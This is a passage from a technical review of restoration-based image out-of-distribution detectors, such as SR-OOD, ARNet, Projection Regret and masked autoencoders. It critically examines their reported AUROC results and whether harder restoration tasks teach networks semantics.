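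These averages may overstate the method's performance. Zhou used a public release of cropped and resized images that others have since cleaned. *READ* (Jiang, Ge and colleagues, 2023) cuts a black border off the cropped images, and other researchers remove artificial noise from the resized ones. Zhou describes neither correction. The method also works best with a classifier trained without weight decay, a common safeguard against overfitting. For one of the two classifiers tested, removing weight decay lowered accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 77 to 72 percent.

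READ also needs a classifier trained on ID labels, but its autoencoder reconstructs pixels. The detector passes the original image and its reconstruction through the classifier and measures the distance between their feature vectors. It then adds the distance from the original's features to the nearest ID class, which doesn't involve reconstruction.

Most of READ's accuracy comes from that second distance. With CIFAR-10 as ID and an existing classifier, the class distance alone averaged an AUROC of 0.902 over nine OOD datasets, compared with 0.754 for reconstruction error alone and 0.908 for the two together. With a retrained classifier, the figures were 0.972, 0.591 and 0.975. On the near-OOD test against CIFAR-100, the full method with the existing classifier scored 0.792, slightly below the 0.797 of an older detector based on class distance.

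Jiang and colleagues' autoencoder also tended to have smaller errors on images simpler than CIFAR-10's, whether they measured the error in pixels or in classifier features. If the autoencoder reproduces a house number almost exactly, the features of the original and the reconstruction will usually be almost the same too. To correct for this, they halve the error of any image whose compressed size is typical of ID images and leave the error unchanged for unusually simple or complex ones. This raised the average from 0.908 to 0.923, so part of the performance comes from a compressor, as in Zeng and Liu's detector.

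The method in *Diffusion-based Layer-wise Semantic Reconstruction for Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) needs an image classifier already trained on ImageNet, but no ID labels. It averages the features from each of five stages of the classifier over all image positions and joins the averages into a vector of 720 numbers. A small diffusion model learns to remove noise from such vectors. At test time, the detector adds noise to an image's vector, restores it, and compares the result with the original by squared error or by cosine similarity, which considers only a vector's direction. Detection was best with light noise, at about steps 3 to 10 out of 100.

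With CIFAR-10 as ID, the detector using cosine similarity had an average AUROC of 0.997 over seven OOD datasets and processed about 1,000 images per second. DDPM-OOD, which restores pixels, had an average AUROC of 0.782 and processed 11 images per second. Cosine similarity works best on easy tests, but squared error was better on near-OOD images. With CIFAR-10 as ID and CIFAR-100 as OOD, the AUROC was 0.875 with squared error and 0.856 with cosine similarity. With the datasets swapped, it was 0.705 with squared error and 0.646 with cosine similarity.

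Yang and colleagues also compared several models on the same features with the same cosine distance, so the differences in score come from the restorer. A plain autoencoder had an average AUROC of 0.812, a variational autoencoder 0.968 and the diffusion model 0.998. The plain autoencoder was the diffusion network without its noise-level input, and its hidden layers were up to twice as wide as the feature vector. With no narrow layer, it could probably learn to copy its input, so the comparison may mainly show the benefit of preventing copying. It doesn't show that restoration taught the diffusion model semantics that the ImageNet features lacked. Yang and colleagues say that performance depends on the quality of those features, and their detector missed some OOD images with colours similar to those of ID images.

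A pretrained network may have learned to ignore fine texture or slight distortions because they rarely matter for its original task. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) warns that distances between such a network's features may miss OOD images that differ only in these ways, and recommends choosing distances according to which changes matter in the application.

### Cancelling the background

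Even a perceptual distance such as LPIPS can depend mainly on the background. *Projection Regret* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model trained on churches and given a picture of a bridge. With moderate noise, the model turns the bridge into a church but keeps the surroundings roughly the same. The church covers only a small part of the picture, so the LPIPS distance can be smaller than for an ordinary church picture whose background is hard to restore.

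Their detector estimates how much of the distance comes from the background and subtracts it. Let $P_t(x)$ be the result of adding noise to $x$ at level $t$ and restoring it, which they call a projection. The detector first makes $x' = P_\alpha(x)$, which should look like an ID image with the same background as $x$. It then projects both images and takes the difference between their distances:

$$S(x) = \mathbb{E}\big[d(x, P_\beta(x))\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[d(x', P_\beta(x'))\big] .$$

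The averages are over random noise. Because $x'$ already shows an ID object, projecting it again should change the background but not the object. Suppose a church picture with a busy background has a distance of 0.40, and its projection has a distance of 0.38. A bridge picture with a plain background has a distance of 0.30, and its projection has a distance of 0.15. The church would rank as stranger on the first distance alone, but subtracting the second leaves 0.02 for the church and 0.15 for the bridge, so the bridge ranks as stranger. The subtraction works only if the background of $x'$ is about as hard to restore as that of $x$.

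Choi and colleagues mainly use a consistency model, which is related to a diffusion model but removes all the noise in one pass. They choose the noise levels by testing how well the detector picks out rotated ID images, so they don't need real OOD images. For CIFAR-10 they add up the scores from eight pairs of noise levels. Each pair takes 840 passes through the network because the method averages over many random projections.

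With CIFAR-10 as ID and CIFAR-100 as OOD, LMD with the same consistency model had an AUROC of 0.620. A single projection scored with LPIPS had 0.667. Subtracting the second distance raised this to 0.760, and combining the eight pairs raised it to 0.775, so most of the gain came from the subtraction. But with the datasets swapped, the full method reached only 0.577, compared with 0.573 for LMD.

A test with coloured digits supports the explanation more directly. The OOD images had the same background colours as the ID images but showed different digits. The AUROC was 0.990, compared with 0.867 for an earlier method that used labels.

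Subtraction doesn't make up for an unsuitable distance, as Choi and colleagues found when they ran their detector with three different ones. CIFAR-10 was ID in each case:

| Distance | SVHN | CIFAR-100 | LSUN | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSIM | 0.328 | 0.629 | 0.650 | 0.620 |
| LPIPS | 0.993 | 0.775 | 0.837 | 0.814 |
| Consistency model's own features | 0.917 | 0.734 | 0.865 | 0.815 |

The last row is close to the second control that SR-OOD lacks, because the features come from the restorer, which was trained on CIFAR-10. These features do nearly as well as LPIPS on CIFAR-100 and slightly better on LSUN and ImageNet. This suggests that a restorer can learn much of what makes a distance useful without an outside network. The evidence isn't conclusive, though, because consistency models can be trained with LPIPS as the loss. If Choi and colleagues did so here, the restorer may have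 learned some of its features from the outside network.

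## Do detectors trained on harder restoration tasks detect better?

Sun and colleagues hypothesise that a model trained on a harder restoration task understands more of the semantics of its training images, and they take better detection as the sign of it. They trained SR-OOD on three tasks: plain reconstruction, inpainting and super-resolution. LPIPS was the score in every case, so the choice of distance can't explain the differences between tasks. With CIFAR-10 as ID, the AUROCs were:

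| OOD dataset | Reconstruction | Inpainting | Super-resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.700 | 0.864 | 0.946 |
| LSUN | 0.748 | 0.743 | 0.960 |
| iSUN | 0.779 | 0.783 | 0.842 |
| Texture | 0.746 | 0.759 | 0.927 |
| Average | 0.743 | 0.787 | 0.919 |

Super-resolution has the highest AUROC on every dataset, between 6 and 25 points above reconstruction. Inpainting is clearly better than reconstruction only on SVHN. On the other three datasets, its AUROC ranges from about half a point lower to 1.3 points higher. If the restorer learned what CIFAR-10's animals and vehicles look like from inpainting, this helped it detect house numbers but hardly helped it detect scenes and textures.

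The comparison is also slightly biased towards the harder tasks, because Sun and colleagues tuned their degradations on OOD images and reconstruction has no degradation to tune.

It also isn't obvious that super-resolution is harder than filling in a black rectangle. The rectangle removes everything in only one area, while shrinking the image removes fine detail everywhere but leaves the rough layout. There is no common scale for comparing the two, and if we call super-resolution harder because it detects better, the hypothesis can never be wrong.

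The pattern doesn't hold when the ID images aren't from CIFAR-10. With CelebA as ID, inpainting is no better than reconstruction on three of the four OOD datasets. This could be because reconstruction already reaches 0.970 against CIFAR-10, which leaves little room for improvement. With pictures of Pokémon characters as ID, plain reconstruction does as well as the harder tasks.

When the OOD images are faces flipped (presumably vertically), super-resolution has an AUROC of 0.902 and reconstruction has 0.959, so the harder task more than doubles the share of wrongly ranked pairs. A ceiling effect could hide a benefit from the harder task but wouldn't make it do worse. This should be the SR-OOD paper's most important test of the hypothesis, because flipping changes only the arrangement of the parts, and a restorer that had learned more about how faces are arranged should do better here.

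One possible reason for the loss is that a shrunken image of a face still shows where the eyes and mouth are. The restorer can sharpen them without having to infer their positions.

Shifting the hole by up to eight pixels barely changed the AUROC, which is also weak evidence against the hypothesis. A hole in the middle usually hides more of the subject than one nearer the edge, so filling it should take more knowledge of the subject. But eight pixels may be too small a shift to test this well.

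### What the input loses in ARNet

Ye and colleagues make a similar claim about semantics but get a different result for downsampling. They tested ARNet's degradations separately and together in one-class tests on CIFAR-10:

| Degradation | What the input loses | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| None (plain autoencoder) | Nothing | 0.593 |
| Halving the resolution | Three quarters of the pixels | 0.578 (0.588 in the text) |
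| Greying | Two of the three colour values per pixel | 0.656 |
| Rotation | Which of four ways is up | 0.822 |
| Greying and rotation | Both of the above | 0.866 |

The amount of information a task removes poorly predicts how much the task improves detection. Rotating an image keeps every pixel value and removes only which of four orientations it had, which is two bits of information. Learning to restore the orientation raises the AUROC by 23 points. Halving the resolution removes three quarters of the pixels, but learning to restore them does not improve the AUROC.

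Ye and colleagues argue that interpolation can undo the downsampling of any image. A local rule like this can't determine which way up a horse should be. If a "harder" task is one that removes more information, ARNet's results contradict the hypothesis. If a harder task is one that requires more knowledge of the subject, the results support the hypothesis, but researchers then have to specify which tasks require such knowledge before looking at the AUROCs. Ye and colleagues do roughly this with their conditions for a useful attribute, which exclude downsampling because it isn't tied to any property of the object.

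The results are also evidence that preventing the network from copying its input is not the only reason restoration helps. Downsampling prevents exact copying too, since a copy of the small image lacks the removed pixels.

The results for individual classes mostly fit the idea that ARNet learns orientation. Rotation raised the AUROC most for horses, from 0.538 to 0.850, and least for frogs and cats, by about 15 points each. Horses in photographs nearly always have their legs at the bottom, while frogs and cats appear in more varied positions. Greying raised the AUROC by 15 points for horses but by less than one for birds, which come in many colours. It is harder to explain why adding greying to rotation helped cars and trucks the most, by almost ten points each, since they also come in many colours.

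Most of ARNet's improvement over a plain autoencoder seems to come from learning to recognise orientation, whether or not the network also restores the image. Ye and colleagues also tested RotNet, which predicts how an image has been rotated but doesn't restore it. Trained on the normal class and scored by its own loss, RotNet averaged 0.833 on CIFAR-10, slightly above the 0.822 of ARNet with rotation alone. On ImageNet photographs grouped into ten broad classes, such as snakes and big cats, RotNet averaged 0.762 and the full ARNet 0.772, compared with 0.508 for a plain autoencoder.

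Restoration does help detect defects. On MVTec AD, a dataset of photographs of manufactured products, ARNet averaged 0.839. GeoTrans, which classifies dozens of geometric transformations, averaged 0.672, below the plain autoencoder's 0.754. A scratch doesn't change a bottle's orientation, so a classifier of transformations is unlikely to respond to it, but comparing pixels can reveal it.

ARNet's results depend on the training loss as well as the restoration task. When Ye and colleagues trained the full network with L1 loss instead of L2, the AUROC for cars fell from 0.898 to 0.820. Leaving out greying instead caused a similar drop, to 0.800. A different training loss could therefore erase or reverse a difference of several points between two tasks.

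ARNet may have the practical advantage of steadier performance, which average AUROCs don't capture. Steadiness matters because a developer without OOD images can't pick the best training run or the best moment to stop. With the digit 7 as the normal class, ARNet's performance fluctuated less late in training than the plain autoencoder's. Over ten runs with the digit 1 as normal, ARNet's AUROC was always above 0.999, while GeoTrans ranged from 0.724 to 0.916. The comparison with GeoTrans overstates ARNet's advantage, however, because GeoTrans has to classify rotations and a 1 looks almost the same upside down.

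### Why the two papers disagree about super-resolution

Downsampling raised SR-OOD's average AUROC by 18 points and lowered ARNet's slightly. The two experiments differ in at least five ways:

| | SR-OOD | ARNet with downsampling |
|---|---|---|
| ID images | All ten classes of CIFAR-10 | One class of CIFAR-10 |
| OOD images | Four other datasets | The other nine classes |
| Distance for scoring | LPIPS | L1 |
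| Downsampling factor | Various in training, one chosen for testing | 2 |
| Restorer | Encoder feeding a pretrained image generator | U-Net trained from scratch |

The choice of distance could account for much of the disagreement. The restorer that averaged 0.919 with LPIPS averaged only 0.535 when Sun and colleagues scored it with L2. Judged by L2 alone, super-resolution looks like a bad task for detection, which is what Ye and colleagues concluded. But nobody has reported results for SR-OOD's reconstruction version scored with L2 or ARNet's downsampling version scored with LPIPS, so super-resolution might beat reconstruction with both distances in SR-OOD's setting.

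The kind of test probably matters as well. CIFAR-10 and SVHN differ in smoothness and colour, while the classes of CIFAR-10 all share one style. Flipped faces are the SR-OOD paper's closest equivalent to a one-class test, because they also share the style of the ID images. Super-resolution detected them less well than reconstruction did, even with LPIPS and the pretrained generator, so the choice of distance can't be the whole explanation. This evidence is limited because the ID dataset also changed, and nobody has run the flipped-image test on SR-OOD with CIFAR-10.

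The downsampling factor is unlikely to explain a gap this large by itself. In Zeng and Liu's tests of their own detector, increasing the factor from 2 to 4 raised the average AUROC by about four points. A larger factor would, however, weaken Ye and colleagues' argument about interpolation, which could be right for a factor of 2 but wrong for super-resolution in general. At a factor of 8, a CIFAR-10 image shrinks to 16 pixels, and interpolating between them gives a blur, so a restorer can reach a low error only by inferring what the blur depicts.

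The effect of the pretrained parts is the hardest to isolate. All three SR-OOD versions use the same kind of generator and the same LPIPS network, so those parts can't on their own explain why one task beats another. They could still make super-resolution more useful than it is in ARNet. A U-Net's skip connections can carry the small image almost directly to the output, where interpolation enlarges it. SR-OOD has to express its output as a code for an image generator, which makes interpolation much harder to learn.

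Researchers could settle most of this by training one restorer on a single CIFAR-10 class at several downsampling factors, along with a reconstruction version of the same network. They would score both with L1 and with LPIPS, and test them against SVHN and the other nine classes. If super-resolution beat reconstruction only on SVHN, its advantage would have more to do with style than with semantics.

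### Tests of masking from 2026

Yamaç, Mustu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?*, come closest to a recent replication, though on MNIST and with masking instead of super-resolution. They took the convolutional autoencoder of Bouman and Heskes, widened its code from two numbers to nine, and trained it on four different sets of normal digits. For each set they trained one version on whole images and one on masked images, with five random seeds. These are the average AUROCs against the remaining digits:

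| Normal digits | Trained on whole images | Trained on masked images |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 2, 4, 5, 6, 8, 9 | 0.704 | 0.700 |
| 1, 2, 5, 7, 8 | 0.910 | 0.900 |
| 2, 3, 6, 9 | 0.829 | 0.814 |
| 4, 5, 7 | 0.893 | 0.881 |

Masking made detection slightly worse in all four cases, both with and without a training penalty that favours sparse codes. Some of these eight differences are no larger than the variation between seeds, but all are in the same direction. Learning to remove noise barely improved detection. With 4, 5 and 7 as the normal digits, it raised the AUROC from 0.893 to 0.895.

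In one respect, this test isolates the effect of the training task better than SR-OOD's does. The network receives the whole image at test time whether or not it trained on masked ones, so any difference comes from what the network learned from the harder task. In SR-OOD, the test image is damaged too, and images from different sources lose different amounts of detail. However, a digit consists of a few strokes, and a small network for digits may not learn from masking what a large network for photographs would.

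Yamaç and colleagues got better results by changing the objective while keeping the damage the same. To the usual restoration loss they add a term that pushes the restoration away from the damaged image:

$$d\big(R(T(x)), x\big) + \max\Big(0,\ \alpha\, d\big(T(x), x\big) - d\big(R(T(x)), T(x)\big)\Big) .$$

The constant $\alpha$ sets how far the restoration must move from the damaged image to avoid a penalty. If the damage changed the image by 10 units and $\alpha$ is 0.5, the restoration must move at least 5 units. A restoration that moves only 2 units incurs a penalty of 5 − 2 = 3. When $\alpha = 0$, the extra term vanishes, which leaves ordinary denoising.

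For the digits 4, 5 and 7, the extra term raised the AUROC only from 0.893 to 0.897. When Yamaç and colleagues trained a second autoencoder in the same way on the codes of the first, the AUROC rose to 0.909, and adding the sparsity penalty raised it to 0.928. Adding masking as well brought it to 0.929. They conclude that masking has some use, but that a network doesn't learn from it which changes to reject.

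In other 2026 work, light masking did better than heavy masking. *Toward Faithful Explanations in Acoustic Anomaly Detection* (2026) applies masked training to spectrograms, which are pictures of sound, and again feeds the network the whole input at test time. Masking 30 percent of the spectrogram in small patches gave the best AUC, while extreme ratios and larger patches did worse. *Identifying the Unknown* (2026), on robots that handle objects, reports that masking between 0 and 30 percent of an image worked better than the 75 percent used in the original masked autoencoder. This result is a less direct test because the network also learns from images with marked anomalies.

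*Masked Diffusion Modeling for Anomaly Detection* (2026) keeps the trained model fixed and varies how much of the input is hidden at test time. On a dataset of vehicle claims, the AUROC rose and then fell as more of the input was hidden. Diffusion detectors face the same trade-off with noise.

Some damage may help, but these results show that more is not always better. They also suggest that the choice of task matters more than its severity. In one-class tests on CIFAR-10, the best method of Yamaç and colleagues averaged 0.717, even though they chose which version of the network to keep using a validation set that contained anomalies. ARNet, which is trained to undo greying and rotation, averaged 0.866. The networks differ, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but Yamaç and colleagues acknowledge that their reconstruction error also does worse than transformation-based methods on several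 CIFAR-100 classes.

### From better detection to semantics

Even where a harder task improves detection, that doesn't show that the network has learned semantics. Sun and colleagues infer semantic learning from the AUROC, then use it to explain the same AUROC. On this reasoning, super-resolution taught the network more than inpainting did because it detects better. No result could count against the hypothesis, because the only measure of understanding is the result that understanding is supposed to explain. They also concede that "semantics" may not be well defined in their work, which makes the problem worse because an independent test would need a definition.

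Better detection does not by itself show that a restorer has learned semantics. The restorer may get colours wrong on OOD images, or the degradation may destroy more detail in them. Averages can also hide poor detection in the cases where semantics would matter most. When Yamaç and colleagues treated 4, 5 and 7 as normal and set the false-alarm rate at about 5 percent, their two-stage detector caught 96 percent of the 0s but only 13 percent of the 9s. A 9 shares most of its strokes with a 4 or a 7, but we would expect a network that had learned what digits are to recognise it as a different digit.

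Ye and colleagues do offer evidence beyond the AUROC on ordinary images. They trained on clean CIFAR-10 images and tested on CIFAR-10-C, which applies 19 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur and fog, to the test images at five levels of severity. They reason that corruption damages low-level information, so a detector that keeps working must rely on something else. ARNet's average AUROC fell from 0.866 to 0.805, while two autoencoder-based detectors, ALOCC and GANomaly, fell to about 0.49, which is no better than chance.

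This is a better test, because a detector that used only fine texture would probably fail it. But it doesn't show that restoration caused the robustness, since GeoTrans, which restores nothing, lost only 5.8 points. Ye and colleagues don't report results for the plain autoencoder or for ARNet with only one of its degradations, so the robustness may come entirely from rotation.

It is also odd that the other two detectors are already at chance at the mildest level of corruption and stay there. GANomaly's AUROC was 0.695 on clean images and 0.483 on the most lightly corrupted ones. If these detectors depended on low-level detail, their performance should decline as the corruption gets worse, as ARNet's does (from 0.843 at the mildest level to 0.755 at the most severe). Something else may have gone wrong, such as a difference in how the images were prepared, in which case the contrast with ARNet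 is weak evidence about semantics.

A network that relies on large shapes can also tolerate corruption without learning what the shapes represent. For example, the dark outline of a horse against a pale field shows which way is up at almost any level of noise. ARNet evidently uses some fine detail too, since its AUROCs were lowest under distorted-glass blur (0.730), impulse noise (0.763) and reduced contrast (0.764), and highest under changes of brightness (0.845).

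The ARNet paper's other evidence is a set of t-SNE plots, which show high-dimensional feature vectors in two dimensions, with similar vectors placed close together. On CIFAR-10, ARNet's features looked more clearly separated by category than those of a plain autoencoder or GANomaly. Ye and colleagues take this to mean that ARNet's features are more semantic, but they judged the separation by eye, and t-SNE plots can change a good deal with the settings.

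A deeper problem is that the plots can't test the claim about semantics, because Ye and colleagues count both separation and overlap as support for it. They cite the separation of different categories in the CIFAR-10 plot and, in the MNIST plot, the cluster that upside-down 9s share with upright 6s.

The MNIST plot does fit how the detector catches a 9, by mistaking it for a 6. Yamaç and colleagues saw something similar with the digit 1, which their second autoencoder often turned into something like a 7. In all 16 configurations trained with the extra term, the second autoencoder moved the codes of anomalous digits closer to those of normal ones. They warn that such a network may provide worse features for a classifier that separates normal from anomalous inputs. A network can therefore be better at detection but worse at distinguishing one kind of object from another, which is nearly the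 opposite of what the hypothesis assumes.

The features of super-resolution networks can be examined without running a detector, and the result is discouraging. In *Discovering Distinctive "Semantics" in Super-Resolution Networks*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2021) added blur and noise to CIFAR-10 test images and compared the features of a classifier with those of two super-resolution networks. The classifier's features still clustered by object class, but the super-resolution networks' features clustered by type of damage, with cats and trucks mixed together, even though these networks had not been trained on blurred or noisy images. They had been trained to enlarge photographs of all kinds, so a restorer trained on one narrow source might behave differently. But if SR-OOD's encoder learned something similar, it could tell blurry house-number crops from sharper photographs by image quality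 alone, regardless of what they show.

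## Does restoring more heavily damaged images teach a network semantics?

Researchers who study feature learning have a more direct test of whether restoration teaches semantics, a question that detection results can't settle. They train a network to restore images, discard the part that produces the output, and measure how well the remaining features identify objects. The test doesn't use OOD images or restoration error.

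The simplest version is linear probing. The researchers freeze the encoder $f$, pass labelled images through it, and train only a linear classifier on its features:

$$\hat{y}(x) = \arg\max_k \big(w_k^\top f(x) + b_k\big).$$

The classifier scores each class $k$ by weighting the encoder's features with a vector $w_k$ and adding a constant $b_k$, then predicts the class with the highest score. Since it can only add up weighted features, it can't reliably tell a cat from a truck unless the encoder's features already largely separate the two. High accuracy on new images is therefore good evidence that the features carry semantics.

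Low accuracy is harder to interpret. Suppose the encoder turns each image into two numbers, and cats get (0,0) or (1,1) while trucks get (0,1) or (1,0). The features determine the class exactly, but no straight line separates the two classes, so linear probing would miss the relationship. The other common test, fine-tuning, further trains the whole encoder with labels. It can use such features, but it can also teach the encoder things it never learned from restoration.

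### From noise to colours and holes

Pathak, Krähenbühl and colleagues (2016) argued in *Context Encoders* that the damage in denoising autoencoders is too local to teach much semantics, an objection Ye and colleagues later repeated. Small holes have the same weakness, but the network can't use nearby pixels as hints to fill a large hole. In one of their examples, it has to supply an entire window missing from the front of a building.

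Removing colour is another way to make the task depend on content. *Self-supervised Visual Feature Learning with Deep Neural Networks* (2019), a survey, argues that a network can colour every pixel correctly only if it recognises objects and groups the pixels of each part. *Colorful Image Colorization* (2016) found that features learned this way fell short of features learned from ImageNet labels. *Split-Brain Autoencoders* (2016) reports that colourisation led to better classification of ImageNet photographs than inpainting did. The network also learned from the reverse task, predicting brightness from colour, but its features were weaker, perhaps because colour alone leaves out much of the detail.

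Pathak and colleagues trained a convolutional encoder and decoder to predict the contents of holes, using L2 error. They then fine-tuned the encoder on PASCAL VOC, a set of labelled photographs, for three recognition tasks. The scores are percentages, and each task has its own accuracy measure:

| Training before fine-tuning | Classification | Object detection | Segmentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (random weights) | 53.3 | 43.4 | 19.8 |
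| Plain autoencoder | 53.8 | 41.9 | 25.2 |
| Filling in holes | 56.5 | 44.5 | 29.7 |
| ImageNet labels | 78.2 | 56.8 | 48.0 |

Filling in holes beats plain reconstruction on all three tasks, as the hypothesis predicts. But the gain in classification is less than three points, compared with 24 points for training with labels. Plain reconstruction hardly helps classification, and makes object detection slightly worse than starting from random weights.

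The position and shape of the holes also affected what the network learned. When the hole was always a square in the centre, the network filled it quite well but learned low-level features tied to the hole's fixed boundary. Holes with random positions or shapes, covering up to a quarter of the image, gave much better features. A network can therefore restore images well without learning features useful for recognition. When texture was enough to fill a hole, a Photoshop tool that copies texture from elsewhere in the picture did slightly better than the trained network.

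### Masked autoencoders

He, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners*, took the argument about nearby hints further. A missing word in a sentence usually takes some understanding to guess, but a missing patch of an image often resembles its neighbours. They therefore remove most of the image. Their method works as follows:

1. Cut a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels into 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels.
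2. Remove 147 of the patches (75 percent) at random.
3. Pass the remaining 49 patches, with their positions, through the encoder, which is a large transformer.
4. Give a smaller transformer, the decoder, the 49 encoded patches and a placeholder for each missing patch. The placeholders are identical except for their positions.
5. Predict the 768 pixel values of each patch, and train both networks to reduce the mean squared error on the missing patches.

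After training, they discard the decoder and give the encoder whole images.

On ImageNet, linear probing accuracy rose steadily from 54.6 percent at the lightest masking to 73.5 percent when 75 percent of the image was missing. The network had used no labels before the probe, so this is strong evidence that restoration can teach a network to distinguish kinds of object. Fine-tuning accuracy, however, was about the same for any masking between 40 and 80 percent, so within that range heavier masking mostly made information about the class easier for a linear classifier to use. With the standard settings, fine-tuning accuracy was 84.9 percent, compared with 82.5 percent for a network trained on the labels from scratch.

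Linear probing also understates what the encoder has learned. When He and colleagues retrained only the last of its 24 blocks, accuracy rose from 73.5 to 81.0 percent.

Accuracy depends partly on the network's design, even with the same masking. Linear probing accuracy fell to 59.6 percent when the encoder also processed the placeholders, which He and colleagues attribute to the encoder getting used to placeholders during training and then receiving whole images without any.

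The decoder's depth mattered too. With one block instead of eight, accuracy fell to 65.5 percent. The paper's explanation is that the last layers of an autoencoder specialise in producing pixels. If the decoder is too shallow, the encoder has to do part of this work, and its final features become less useful for recognition. This is a problem for restoration-based detectors because they measure error at the output, while the most semantic features may be in the middle of the network.

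### When masking hides too much

Kong, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Masked Autoencoders via Hierarchical Latent Variable Models*, offer a theory of what the encoder learns from a given mask. They treat an image as the product of a hierarchy of hidden variables. Those at the top represent what the image shows, those lower down represent finer details such as texture, and the pixels are at the bottom. For every mask there is a smallest set of variables $c$ that accounts for everything the hidden and visible parts have in common:

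$$x_{\text{hidden}} = g_1(c, s_1), \qquad x_{\text{visible}} = g_2(c, s_2).$$

Here $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the remaining details of each part, and $s_1$ is independent of $c$ and $s_2$. Kong and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the encoder recovers all the information in $c$. The mask therefore determines how semantic the features are.

As a small example, suppose a variable "dog" generates the variables "ear" and "leg", and each of these generates two patches. Their algorithm for finding $c$ then gives these results:

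| Hidden patches | Visible patches | Shared variables $c$ |
|---|---|---|
| One ear patch | One ear patch, both leg patches | Ear |
| Both ear patches | Both leg patches | Dog |
| One ear patch, one leg patch | One ear patch, one leg patch | Ear and leg |
| One ear patch, both leg patches | One ear patch | Ear |

If one patch of a dog's ear is hidden, the network can restore it from the other ear patch. If the whole ear is hidden, its only link to the visible leg is that both belong to a dog. If only one ear patch is visible, it gives information about the rest of the image only through the variable "ear", so the features become low-level again. The second and third masks both hide half of the image, but only the second forces the network to learn about the dog.

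The theory thus predicts that both very light and very heavy masking lead to low-level features. Kong and colleagues tested this on ImageNet with a smaller transformer than that of He and colleagues:

| Share masked | Linear probing (%) | Same classifier on sketches (%) | Shape bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 47.5 | 7.3 | 0.135 |
| 25% | 53.6 | 10.3 | 0.255 |
| 50% | 60.1 | 12.6 | 0.246 |
| 75% | 67.4 | 15.5 | 0.256 |
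| 90% | 63.0 | 10.5 | 0.201 |

Shape bias measures how much a network relies on shape rather than texture to classify images. All three measures fall as masking increases from 75 to 90 percent, as predicted. However, Kong and colleagues also describe the features at 90 percent as similar to those at 10 percent. The probing results don't support that, since accuracy on photographs is still higher at 90 percent than at 50 percent.

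The results on sketches fit the theory better. Sketches have outlines but little natural colour or texture, and the network trained with 90 percent masking does only about as well on them as the one trained with 25 percent. Very heavy masking seems to produce features that work on photographs but rely more on texture.

The proof assumes that the functions linking the levels are invertible and that one of the decoder's inputs is random, although that input is fixed in a real masked autoencoder. More importantly for practice, nobody knows the true hierarchy behind a set of photographs, so a developer can't use the theory to predict how much masking is too much.

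### The error is mostly about something else

Balestriero and LeCun (2024) make the strongest case against learning semantics from restoration in *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception*. They use principal component analysis to sort the directions in pixel space by how much the images vary along them. A network that minimises pixel error should learn the directions with the most variance first, but these may not be the ones that identify objects.

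To test this, they trained classifiers on filtered versions of TinyImageNet. Accuracy was 45 percent when the images kept only the top directions, which account for 90 percent of the pixel variance, and 55 percent when they kept only the bottom directions, which account for 20 percent.

These figures support a weaker claim than the paper's title. The two sets of directions overlap, since their shares add up to 110 percent, so they don't divide cleanly into useful and useless parts. TinyImageNet has 200 classes, so guessing would give 0.5 percent accuracy, and directions that give 45 percent are still informative. The pattern also disappears for datasets whose images have no background. The low-variance directions of photographs mostly contain fine, low-level detail such as edges, so the classifier still had to work out which objects the edges belonged to.

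Even so, the mismatch is a problem for pixel error. Suppose images vary in only two directions: overall brightness, with a variance of 100, and a pattern that separates cats from dogs, with a variance of 1. A linear autoencoder with a one-number code keeps the brightness and discards the pattern. It loses only about 1 percent of the variance, but all of the information that distinguishes the classes. Balestriero and LeCun saw nonlinear autoencoders learn the high-variance directions early in training and the others much later. This may explain why He and colleagues still saw linear probing improve after 1,600 epochs.

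Balestriero and LeCun also prove that adding Gaussian noise doesn't help a linear model. With noise of variance $\sigma$ on every pixel, the best code ranks a direction of variance $\lambda$ by

$$\frac{\lambda^2}{\lambda + \sigma}.$$

For $\sigma = 10$, the formula gives about 91 for the brightness direction in the example and about 0.09 for the cat-dog pattern. A direction with more variance always gets a higher value, so no amount of noise changes the order, and the code keeps the same directions. This fits the result of Yoon and colleagues, whose denoising autoencoder detected SVHN no better than a plain one. But the proof doesn't extend to diffusion models, which are nonlinear and have no narrow code.

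Masking can change the order. In the linear model, hiding whole patches acts like noise shared by neighbouring pixels, so it disturbs some directions more than others. Balestriero and LeCun calculated that masking would make the resulting code more useful for classifying CIFAR-100 images. For a dataset of Arabic digits, it would make the code less useful unless the mask hid single pixels rather than patches. The digits have plain backgrounds, so the directions needed for restoration and recognition were already much the same. This may be why masking didn't help Yamaç and colleagues detect unfamiliar MNIST digits.

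### Pixels, codes and borrowed features

If pixels are a poor target, a network could predict some other description of the missing patches. Pathak and colleagues had already wondered whether learning good features required accurate pixels at all. He and colleagues tried several targets with the same masking:

| Target for each missing patch | Linear probing (%) | Fine-tuning (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 73.5 | 84.9 |
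| Pixels, normalised within each patch | 73.9 | 85.4 |
| The 96 largest principal components | 72.3 | 84.6 |
| Codes from another network | 71.6 | 85.3 |

Predicting only the largest principal components made the features slightly worse, which is consistent with Balestriero and LeCun's claim that the low-variance detail is useful. Normalising each patch, which makes faint local contrasts count for more, slightly improved the features.

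The codes came from a separate network that turns image patches into entries from a fixed vocabulary. Predicting these codes had no advantage over predicting normalised pixels. This may not be a fair test of predicting semantic features, because the separate network had also learned by reconstructing images and its codes may describe local appearance rather than content.

More recent work on image restoration takes semantic features from another network instead of predicting them. *RAM++* (Zhang, Qin and colleagues, 2025) trains one network to repair many kinds of damage, including rain, haze, noise and blur. The network first learns to fill in damaged images that have half of their pixels hidden, with the clean images as the target. A second network chooses which pixels to hide and favours regions that are difficult for the first network, which tend to be rich in texture. In a later training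 stage, the first network also receives features from DINOv2, a large general-purpose image network.

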